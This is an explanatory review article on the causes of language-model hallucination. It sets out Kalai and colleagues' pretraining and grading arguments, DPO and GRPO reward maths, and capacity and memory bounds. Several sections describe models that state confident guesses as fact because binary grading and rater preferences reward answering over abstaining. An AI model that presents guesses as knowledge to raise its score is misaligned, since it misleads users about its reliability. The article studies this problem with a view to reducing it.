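# Do rewards or capacity limits cause hallucination? The evidence from factuality and abstention training

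## Hallucination, post-training and the question of cause

A large language model computes how probable each possible next word of a text is. It produces answers by drawing one word after another from these probabilities, and some of its answers to factual questions are false. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

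The model could have replied with the right date, a wrong one, or "I don't know". A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact, so the three wrong dates it gave all count. *Abstention* means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, as the model would have done by replying "I don't know". Refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour, even when the wording is similar.

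Some researchers use the word hallucination more broadly. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) adopts Huang and colleagues' distinction between *faithfulness* errors, which go against a document or instruction in the prompt, and *factuality* errors, which conflict with verifiable facts about the world. The dispute over rewards and capacity mostly concerns factuality errors in answers that a model produces from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), without looking anything up.

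A wrong answer alone does not show what caused it. A model that gives three different dates in three attempts appears to be guessing, whereas the same wrong date every time would look more like an error learned from the training text. Graders that compare strings also mark some correct answers wrong when the answer key lacks that form of the name.

### The training stages and their signal about truth

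In *pretraining*, developers run the model over a large body of text and adjust the weights so that the word that comes next becomes more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in this text is labelled true or false, so the model can learn what is true only from what people tend to write. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the more accurate model scores worse. Asked where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, a model that almost always produces "idk, probably Paris?" is nearly always correct, but the pretraining objective penalises it heavily whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica, gets a much better score.

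*Post-training* is all the training that follows pre-training. It usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which people write good replies to sample prompts and the model learns to reproduce them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 such prompts for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The accuracy of the replies depends on the people who write them, but nobody at this stage grades the answers the model would give on its own.

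*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) grades the model's own answers. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, trained a second network (the reward model) to predict those rankings, and then adjusted the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The signal is what labelers prefer, so it depends on their instructions, and a falsehood they miss goes unpenalized. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first during training, and switched to truthfulness and harmlessness first only for the final evaluations. They also told labelers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect that this is partly why their models hedged on easy questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin when a cannonball hits it. Older rewards therefore differed in how they treated uncertainty, and at least one early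 version rewarded expressing doubt.

The most direct signal comes from *reinforcement learning with checkable rewards*, where a program replaces the reward model. In *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, the program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or tests whether a reply obeys a formatting constraint. This signal measures correctness only on the training questions. The 8-billion-parameter Tulu model's score rose from 84.3 to 87.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but fell from 29.3 to 29.1 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things.

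The same check works for a short factual question with an answer key. It is harder to apply to a biography with fifty claims because, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, no program can reliably verify such a text. A check on the final answer also cannot distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists reduced abstention among the side effects of this kind of training.

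### DPO, GRPO and the KL penalty

Most of the experiments on hallucination use one of two training methods. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does away with the separate reward model and trains on ranked pairs of responses. Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

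Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ is the one that lost. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a response, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is written $\rho(y)$, so $\log \rho(y_w)$ measures how far training has raised the probability of the winner, and $\log \rho(y_l)$ does the same for the loser. The constant $\beta$ scales the difference between the two logarithms. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$. The minus sign and the outer logarithm make the loss large when that probability is small, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pairs.

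At the start both ratios equal 1, so the sigmoid term is $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on each update.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. It also falls when both responses become less probable, provided the less preferred one drops further, so a falling loss does not prove that the model has become more likely to produce the better answer. Truth is not a term in the formula and affects training only through the ranking of responses. Tian and colleagues, for example, prefer whichever response has the higher estimated share of true claims. An abstention can also be the preferred response.

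*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), works with numerical rewards. For each question the model generates a group of responses, 64 in the original experiments, and a reward function scores each one. The method then compares each score $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes a response more probable if its value $\hat{A}_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. For example, suppose the model gives eight replies to the birthday question, of which one is correct, five are wrong and two are abstentions. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, $\hat{A}_i$ is +2.65 for the correct reply and −0.38 for each of the others, including the abstentions. If wrong answers get −1 instead, the values are +2.12 for the correct reply, −0.71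 for each wrong date and +0.71 for each abstention, so training makes "I don't know" more probable.

When all the replies in a group earn the same reward, GRPO makes no update. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a central weakness of the method, because it means the model learns nothing when every sampled answer is wrong. GRPO therefore doesn't help a model find the right birthday if the model never produces it, and doesn't push a model towards abstaining if it never abstains, however large the reward for abstaining.

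Both methods usually include a brake. The *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), holds a model near its starting point. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

that is, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the distance from the reference model. In GRPO this distance is a separate term in the loss, while DPO has it built in through the two ratios. The reason for the brake is that a reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it learned from, and a language model that drifts far enough away will find responses that score well and are bad. *Tulu 3* saw something similar even with checkable rewards: a weaker penalty let the model move further, and its average score across other tests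 typically dropped. Some recipes leave the penalty out all the same, among them the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), to encourage exploration.

The effect of changing the reward depends on the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues restate a known result, that the best possible model under this objective is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Suppose the reference model answers the birthday question with "I don't know" 2% of the time and with a wrong date otherwise, and the new reward scores an abstention one point above a wrong answer. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share of abstentions rises to about 13%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it rises above 99%. Real training stops well short of this ideal, so the numbers only show the direction of the effect. If an experimenter changes the reward and sees little effect,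 the result may reflect the choice of $\beta$ more than the cause of hallucination.

### Counting hallucinations

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstains on 15.

- *Coverage* is the share of questions that it answers: 85 of 100, or 85%.
- *Risk* is the share of its answers that are wrong: 25 of 85, or about 29%.
- *Hallucination rate* is wrong answers as a share of all questions: 25 of 100, or 25%.

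The first two measures come from work on classifiers that may decline to classify. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections. OpenAI reports all three kinds of reply for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, so coverage and risk can be calculated from those figures.

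| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Risk | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60 | 25 | 15 | 85% | 29% | 25% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 48% | 54% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 99% | 76% | 75% |

The first two rows have nearly the same hallucination rate, though the first model answers far more questions and is right far more often when it does. Any single score implicitly assigns a value to abstention. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains that accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while hallucination rate counts it as a right one.

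This makes the hallucination rate easy to lower. If the model with 60 correct answers withholds every fifth answer at random, it has 48 correct, 20 wrong and 32 abstentions. Its hallucination rate drops from 25% to 20%, but its risk is still 29%, because it has become no better at telling its good answers from its bad ones. Real comparisons have the same problem. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave matching descriptions in 38.80% of cases, but their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67%, because Llama abstained much more. The equal scores do not necessarily show equal knowledge, as *KGHaluBench* takes them to, since Llama might have got some of the questions it declined right.

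Papers also define hallucination differently. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) counts any answer to a question on which the model should have abstained, so on a test without supporting documents, even a true answer from memory is a hallucination. Ouyang and colleagues counted information that did not appear in the input text. Neither figure is directly comparable with the ones above.

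### If a new reward reduces hallucination, was the old one the cause?

Suppose developers retrain the model from the example with a reward that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and its wrong answers fall from 25 to 10. The drop suggests, but does not prove, that the old reward caused the other 15. On this *reward explanation*, models hallucinate because post-training and grading favour guessing over abstaining. On the *capacity explanation*, they hallucinate because they did not store the fact, cannot recall it, or cannot detect that they lack it.

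The drop from 25 wrong answers to 10 fits either view unless we know what happened to the other 15. If they became abstentions, the model may lack those facts as much as before, and the reward has changed only what it outputs when it lacks them. But if the 60 correct answers also stayed correct, something in the model must have distinguished them from the 15, which is evidence against the idea that it could not detect which facts it lacked. If some of the 15 became correct instead, the facts were probably in the weights already, since rewarding a right answer to one question does not supply the answer to another.

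The word "cause" is ambiguous here because a falsehood can originate in one stage of training and persist because of another. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining creates errors even from error-free text, and that the grading of later stages lets them persist. Their later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), presents hallucination as an incentive problem and not an inherent deficiency of language models. OpenAI is more careful in its summary of the 2025 paper, where it grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Experiments that change the reward in post-training mainly test why hallucinations persist, and even a successful one does not show where they originated.

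The best remedy for hallucination depends on its cause. If rewards cause it, developers can reduce it in the models they already have by changing the rewards and persuading benchmark makers to stop treating "I don't know" as a wrong answer. If the model lacks the facts, abstaining makes it safer but doesn't help the person who wanted the birthday. Helping that person requires more knowledge in training, a larger model, or retrieval (fetching documents when the question arrives). If a model cannot tell which of its answers are wrong, rewarding it for abstaining will remove right answers along with wrong ones, much as random withholding did above.

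## The explanation from rewards

Kalai and colleagues (2025) give the most developed version of the reward explanation. They combine a pretraining argument about where errors come from with a grading argument about why errors survive post-training. Either argument could be right even if the other were wrong. The grading argument matters more for the reward explanation, and it is the only one mentioned in the title of the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues (2026).

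The word "objective" means something different in each argument. In pretraining it is the loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, and in post-training it is a reward for a whole reply. The claim that "the training objective makes models guess" could refer to either. Changing the reward in post-training does not change the pretraining loss.

### Why pretraining produces errors

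The pretraining argument assumes that the training text contains no false statements. Real text contains many, and models repeat some of them, but the assumption rules out copying as the source of the model's errors. Kalai and colleagues then divide all plausible statements into a valid set $V$ and a set of errors $E$. For one person's birthday, written in a fixed format, one date is valid and the other 364 are errors.

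The next step compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half the statements come from the same source as the training text and half are errors drawn at random, and a classifier has to label each one valid or invalid. Any language model can serve as the classifier: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

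$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model produces an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements that it misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). The last term, $\delta$, measures *miscalibration*, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements, as a group, occur in the source of the text.

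The bound follows from the two mistakes that the classifier can make. The first is to accept errors. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model produces these errors at least as often as a random draw from $E$ would. The second is to reject valid statements. If the rejected statements make up 30% of the source text, then statements below the cut-off must also make up 30% of the model's output, give or take $\delta$. Nearly all of that output is false, because the valid statements below the cut-off have a probability of at most $1/|E|$ each, or $|V|/|E|$ together. Adding the two cases gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because valid statements and errors each make up half of the test.

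If a birthday is missing from a model's training text and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each date gets 1/365. This is just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It is wrong on half the test, and $\delta$ is 0. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

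The bound still allows a model that never errs. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), the notes of a lecture by Kalai, checks the bound against three such models. A model that has learned the source perfectly and one that recites random valid statements both classify almost without mistakes, so the bound does not imply that they err. A model that always replies "I don't know" classifies badly, but its $\delta$ is close to 1, because it puts all its probability on a reply that is much less common in the text.

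So a model that lacks the facts can avoid errors only by departing from the frequencies in the text, and the pretraining loss penalises that departure. If the model gives a group of statements too little total probability, raising their probabilities by the same factor and rescaling the rest lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor has size $\delta$, so $\delta$ is 0 at a minimum. Training may stop short of a minimum, so this step also needs evidence from real models. Kalai and colleagues point to OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but matched it less closely after reinforcement learning.

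### Facts that appear only once

Applying the bound requires an estimate of how many statements a model cannot classify. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues use the *singleton rate*: the share of training examples that concern a fact found nowhere else in the data. Suppose a text states 1,000 birthdays, and 200 of them belong to people whose birthdays it states only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses that share, 20%, to estimate the probability that the next birthday from the same source will belong to someone new. A calibrated model states birthdays for new people about as often as the source does, but it can only guess the dates. Its guesses are wrong 364 times out of 365, so about 20% of its statements about birthdays are false.

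The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and $\delta = 0$, a billion examples give a minimum error rate of about 19%. A million examples give only 8%, and for the 1,000 birthdays above the correction exceeds the singleton rate, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

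The theorem uses the singletons, birthdays mentioned only once in the training data, to estimate how much is missing from that data. It does not imply that models get the singletons wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that the bound is nearly tight by describing a learner that memorises every date it has seen, singletons included, and guesses only for people who don't appear in the data. The theorem therefore applies even to a model with a perfect memory, and memory limits are an additional source of error. The theorem assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text does, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. They expect more errors where this assumption fails.

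A model may also fail to classify because of its design, even when it has enough data. A *trigram model*, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two, cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because the word "she" or "he" lies too far back. On a test with equal numbers of both, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Kalai and colleagues suspect a similar weakness in DeepSeek-V3, which in ten trials counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out letter by letter and gets the correct count of one.

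Much of this supports the capacity explanation. The unseen birthday is not in the weights, and the trigram model cannot represent the distinction it needs. The pretraining loss leads the model to name a date anyway, because people who write about birthdays usually name one. Post-training could change this without teaching the model any new facts. In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala said he sees no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce hallucination to zero.

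### Why binary grading never favours abstention

According to the grading argument, post-training falls short of this because of how people score models. *Binary grading* gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering earns $p$ points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. This holds even for guessing a birthday, where $p$ is 1 in 365. Over 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that guesses would on average earn about three points and make about 997 false statements. It would still rank above a model that abstains every time, which would make no false statements but earn no points.

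Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs a test-taker has about which answer is right, as long as some answer could be right. The result also applies to models that search the web, since guessing still raises the expected score when the search fails.

Now let a wrong answer cost $L$ points. Answering is better than abstaining if

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

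With $L = 1$ the model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong, and with $L = 9$ only when $p$ is above 0.9. To obtain a chosen threshold $t$, the grader sets $L = t/(1-t)$. For $t = 0.75$ this gives a penalty of 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, which is a slip, since a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at two thirds.)

A grader can avoid negative marks and get the same behaviour by giving $t$ points for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering then earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns $t$, so the model should answer when $p > t$. Multiplying each score under the penalty scheme by $1-t$ and adding $t$ gives the score under the credit scheme. GRPO standardises the scores within each group, so the two schemes produce identical updates. The table gives the average score for answering and for abstaining when $t = 0.75$.

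| Probability of being correct | Binary grading | Penalty of 3 for a wrong answer | Credit of 0.75 for abstaining | Better choice at $t = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 against 0 | −0.60 against 0 | 0.60 against 0.75 | Abstain |
| 0.75 | 0.75 against 0 | 0 against 0 | 0.75 against 0.75 | Either |
| 0.90 | 0.90 against 0 | 0.60 against 0 | 0.90 against 0.75 | Answer |

The rule works only as well as the model's estimate of $p$. If a model puts its confidence at 0.9 on answers that are right half the time, it will answer, as the rule requires, and lose one point per question on average under the penalty of 3. The derivation shows what a model should do if it estimates $p$ well, but not whether real models estimate it well enough.

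Kalai and colleagues also want each question to include the threshold and the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious their model should be, and no single model will be best for every penalty. If the prompt gives the threshold, one model can be best at every threshold by answering whenever it is at least that confident. They call this *behavioral calibration*, and evaluators can check it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds. The lecture notes by Kalai and colleagues call such a stated scheme an *open rubric* and report that four recent models abstained more often under one.

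### How benchmarks grade abstention

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks in mid-2025. They chose benchmarks from two curated leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, which have influential leaderboards of their own.

| Benchmarks | What earns the points | Credit for "I don't know" |
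|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | The right option in a multiple-choice question | None |
| BBH | The right option or an exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | An answer equivalent to the solution | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | The right option or an equivalent answer | None |
| IFEval | A text that follows the instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | A software patch that passes the tests | None |
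| WildBench | A mark from 1 to 10, given by a language model | Partial |

Even WildBench, the exception, may favour guessing. Under its instructions, a fair response with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6, while one that does not meaningfully help the user scores 3 or 4. An honest "I don't know" could easily score lower than an answer containing hallucinations.

Ten prominent benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues mention exceptions elsewhere. HELM's safety leaderboard includes a test of social bias in which "I don't know" is often the correct answer, and Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration separately. The sample does support their narrower point that the most prominent benchmarks don't reward abstaining. They argue that existing hallucination tests have had so little effect because a model that does well on one of them by abstaining will lose points on the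 many other benchmarks.

Changing the scoring rule can reverse a ranking. On the SimpleQA figures from OpenAI given earlier, o4-mini has slightly more correct answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A model that abstained on every question would score 0 and beat both, so penalizing wrong answers doesn't guarantee a useful model either.

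### Do developers optimise models for these scores?

The proof about binary grading concerns the best strategy for a test-taker. It applies to a language model only if somebody trained or selected the model for its score, and this is the weakest premise in the argument.

The premise clearly holds where the grade is itself the reward, as in reinforcement learning with checkable answers, where grading is typically binary. But such training usually covers mathematics and code, where the model has to work out an answer rather than recall it. The premise can explain invented birthdays only if a habit of always answering carries over from solving equations to recalling facts. The benchmarks in the survey have the same problem, since most of them test reasoning, programming or instruction following.

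Elsewhere the influence is less direct. Developers run benchmarks, compare versions of a model and publish the results. Kalai and colleagues note that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and that OpenAI has published results on much the same benchmarks. These reports show that the companies care about the scores, but supporting the premise would also require evidence of how often a company rejected a version because abstaining more lowered its score.

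The pressure to guess is probably real but uneven, and some developers have chosen to resist it. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues add that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank expressing uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong. According to their lecture notes, Anthropic used an evaluation in 2026 that subtracts a point for each error and gives 0 for an abstention.

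GPT-4's measured calibration worsened after reinforcement learning, but this does not settle whether rewards or capacity limits cause hallucination, because the training involved more than one reward and the multiple-choice format offered no way to abstain. To isolate the effect of grading, an experimenter has to change the reward and hold the rest of the training fixed.

### Objections and replies

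One objection is that hallucination is mathematically inevitable, so no reward could eliminate it. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, defend this view with a *diagonal argument*. They list every possible model and every possible input, then define a "truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, the second model's output on the second input, and so on, so that every model is wrong on at least one input. They add that no program can decide for every other program whether it will eventually stop, so a model that answers all such questions must get infinitely many wrong.

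The proofs require a model to always be right, which is a stricter requirement than never stating a falsehood. In the diagonal argument, any output that differs from the constructed truth counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know". In the argument about programs, the model may output only 0 or 1, so it cannot abstain. Mohsin and colleagues themselves describe this as a choice between refusing, which leaves the model incomplete, and answering, which leads to hallucination. As a counterexample, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that has a database of known questions and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, though few people would want to use it. Mohsin and colleagues also list binary grading among the causes of hallucination, so the two papers agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

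Another objection from the capacity side is that a model may need to be large and capable to identify the questions it cannot answer. Kalai and colleagues reply that this can be easier for a model with no knowledge of a subject. A small model with no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to assess whether it can answer each one. They also argue that calibration takes much less computation than accuracy. The Māori example is persuasive when a model lacks a whole subject, but less so for birthdays, because a model has learned thousands of them but not millions of others, and has to distinguish them one by one.

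Penalties are also hard to set in practice, as Kalai and colleagues point out in the lecture notes, because no benchmark can match each penalty to the consequences of the error. Misstating how much weight an elevator can carry is worse than getting an acronym wrong, and even a wrong birthday can matter if a hospital uses it to identify a patient. Their answer is the open rubric, which states the penalty in the question. The exact number then matters less, because the test measures whether the model adapts to it. A fixed penalty of 1 for every error still rewards a guess that has a 60% chance of being right, whatever is at stake.

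### Raters who prefer confident answers

The people who rank responses for RLHF may also create pressure to answer rather than abstain. If they prefer confident, detailed answers, the reward model will learn that preference and training will pass it on to the language model. This could happen even if every benchmark gave credit for abstaining.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found a bias against text that expresses uncertainty in the human preference data that developers use in post-training. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) had models write answers that were more or less assertive, and found that the tone skewed how many factual errors annotators reported. It also offers preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models more assertive. The experiment on tone is more worrying for factuality because it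 suggests that confidence affects whether raters notice a falsehood, as well as how much they like the answer.

However, instructions can push raters against this preference, as they did for InstructGPT. Kalai and colleagues cite a related problem that involves detail rather than confidence. Language models used as graders sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. New scoring rules for benchmarks would not remove these biases. Developers would have to change the instructions to raters, or check the claims in each response before anyone ranks it.

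## The explanation from capacity

A model may give the wrong birthday for someone because no training document contained the date, because training did not store it in the weights, because the weights hold it but the question does not elicit it, or because the model cannot tell that its answer is unreliable. "Capacity" often refers to all four limits, although each calls for a different remedy.

| Limit | Example | Remedy |
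|---|---|---|
| Absence | A birthday that no training document mentions | Add the fact to the training data, or retrieve it |
| Storage | A digit paired with a made-up name, which a model gets wrong after 20 exposures in training | A larger model, more training on such facts, or retrieval |
| Recall | A model can answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club), but not which famous band played its first gig there | Reasoning before the answer, or post-training that improves recall |
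| Self-knowledge | A model states a right birthday and a wrong one with equal confidence | Better calibration, or a separate detector of errors |

A model may lack the right answer because the fact was absent from its training data, wasn't stored, or can't be recalled. Poor self-knowledge explains only why the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, so it usually occurs together with one of these other limits. Retrieval can supply the missing fact in all three cases, but a system that searches only when necessary must recognize when it needs to search. The singleton bound of Kalai and colleagues concerns only facts absent from the training data.

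### How much a model can store

In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li published scaling laws estimating that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Specifying one birthday among 365 takes $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits. At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could store nearly two billion birthdays if it used none of its capacity for the names or anything else.

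In practice, the room for arbitrary facts is much smaller. Guo and Li (2026) give two reasons in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. Training methods discourage pure memorisation, and facts compete for the weights with language and reasoning, which do more to lower the training loss. The relevant capacity is therefore the memory that training devotes to a given set of facts, which cannot be determined from the parameter count.

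### An error floor for facts the model has seen

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate what happens when that memory is too small. Imagine $N$ possible questions with $K$ possible answers each, and let chance decide which answer is right. A learner sees the answers to $M$ of the questions, keeps at most $B$ bits, and then has to answer a question picked at random from all $N$. Let $s = M/N$ be the share of questions whose answers it has seen, and $r = B/M$ the number of bits it has for each of those answers. Its error rate $\mathcal{E}$ then satisfies

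$$\mathcal{E} \;\geq\; s\,\delta^{\star}(r) + (1-s)\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

The first term covers the questions whose answers the learner saw, and $\delta^{\star}(r)$ is the lowest error rate possible with $r$ bits per fact. The second term covers the questions whose answers it never saw, so it can only guess.

The proof starts from the fact that $B$ bits of memory can carry at most $B$ bits of information about the $M$ answers, which leaves $r$ bits for each. Rate-distortion theory, which studies how much error a compressed copy must contain, then gives the number of bits per answer that it takes to keep the share of errors down to $D$:

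$$R_K(D) = \log_2 K - h_2(D) - D\log_2(K-1)$$

Here $h_2(D)$ is the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability $D$. Perfect recall ($D = 0$) requires $\log_2 K$ bits per fact, which is 3.32 bits for ten possible answers. The function $\delta^{\star}$ inverts this relation, giving the minimum error rate for a given number of bits per fact. It is zero when $r$ is at least $\log_2 K$. Below that threshold, some errors are unavoidable even on facts from the training data.

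Wang and colleagues work through a case with 5,000 questions, ten possible answers and 160 bits of memory.

| Facts seen | Bits per fact | Lowest error on facts seen | Lowest error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.4 | 0% | 89.6% |
| 50 | 3.2 | 1.1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65.3% | 87.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.032 | 83.1% | 83.1% |

As the learner sees more facts, it gets worse on the ones it has seen but better overall. It could store 48 answers exactly and guess the rest, but it would be wrong on 89.1% of all questions. Storing a little information about all 5,000 facts leads to fewer errors, but only because the learner has to answer every question. If it could abstain, it could answer only those 48 questions and make no errors.

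The theorem assumes that the answers follow no pattern. Real facts often do, and one stored fact can answer several questions, so the same amount of memory can answer more of them. But the theorem also favours the learner by assuming that the list of questions it has seen takes up none of its memory, which leaves all of it for the answers. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a limit on memorising unstructured facts, not as a complete theory of hallucination.

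In their experiments, they paired random names with random digits from 0 to 9 and trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to give the digit for each name. They used LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small add-on, or adapter, whose size depends on a number called the rank. The model saw each fact in two wordings, ten times each. The table gives its error rate on those same facts; random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

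| Adapter rank | 512 facts | 2,048 facts | 8,192 facts | 28,672 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.2% | 11.8% | 70.4% | 88.4% |
| 16 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 86.2% |
| 64 | 2.1% | 3.0% | 10.5% | 71.2% |

Errors increase with the number of facts, and a larger adapter delays the increase, which matches the theory. Errors are also less frequent when the answers share structure. The error rate was 9.1% when 8,192 questions depended on only 820 independent facts, compared with 44.7% when every question had its own random answer.

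These figures don't measure the bound itself. The 28,672 digits amount to about 95,000 bits, while even the smallest adapter has millions of weights, so a shortage of bits alone is unlikely to explain an error rate of 88%. The adapter also had to learn to distinguish the names, which the theorem takes as given, and training may have used its capacity inefficiently. Wang and colleagues treat the rank only as a proxy for memory.

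Some of the models' errors look more like failures of recall than a lack of capacity. With 512 facts, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on 3.5% of questions in a familiar form and 15.2% of paraphrases. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to facts being stored too imprecisely to be recalled when the wording changes. But the model answered nearly all the familiar questions correctly, so most of the digits were evidently in its weights.

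### Why a shortage of memory can produce confident errors

Guo and Li try to explain why a model with too little memory would state falsehoods with confidence rather than forget some facts and abstain when asked about them. They turn the problem into *membership testing*, in which the model gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1 instead of producing answers. The facts are a small random subset of all plausible claims. The model is trained on every fact, and every other claim counts as false. Because training leaves out no facts in this "closed world," a model with enough memory would never err.

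Let $\mu_K$ be the distribution of the model's scores on facts and $\mu_N$ the distribution on false claims. The theorem says that, when facts are a vanishingly small share of plausible claims, the least memory needed per fact is

$$\min_{\mu_K,\,\mu_N}\; \text{KL}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N)$$

where the minimum runs over all pairs of distributions that keep the errors within set limits. A model needs more bits to give facts scores that differ more from those of false claims.

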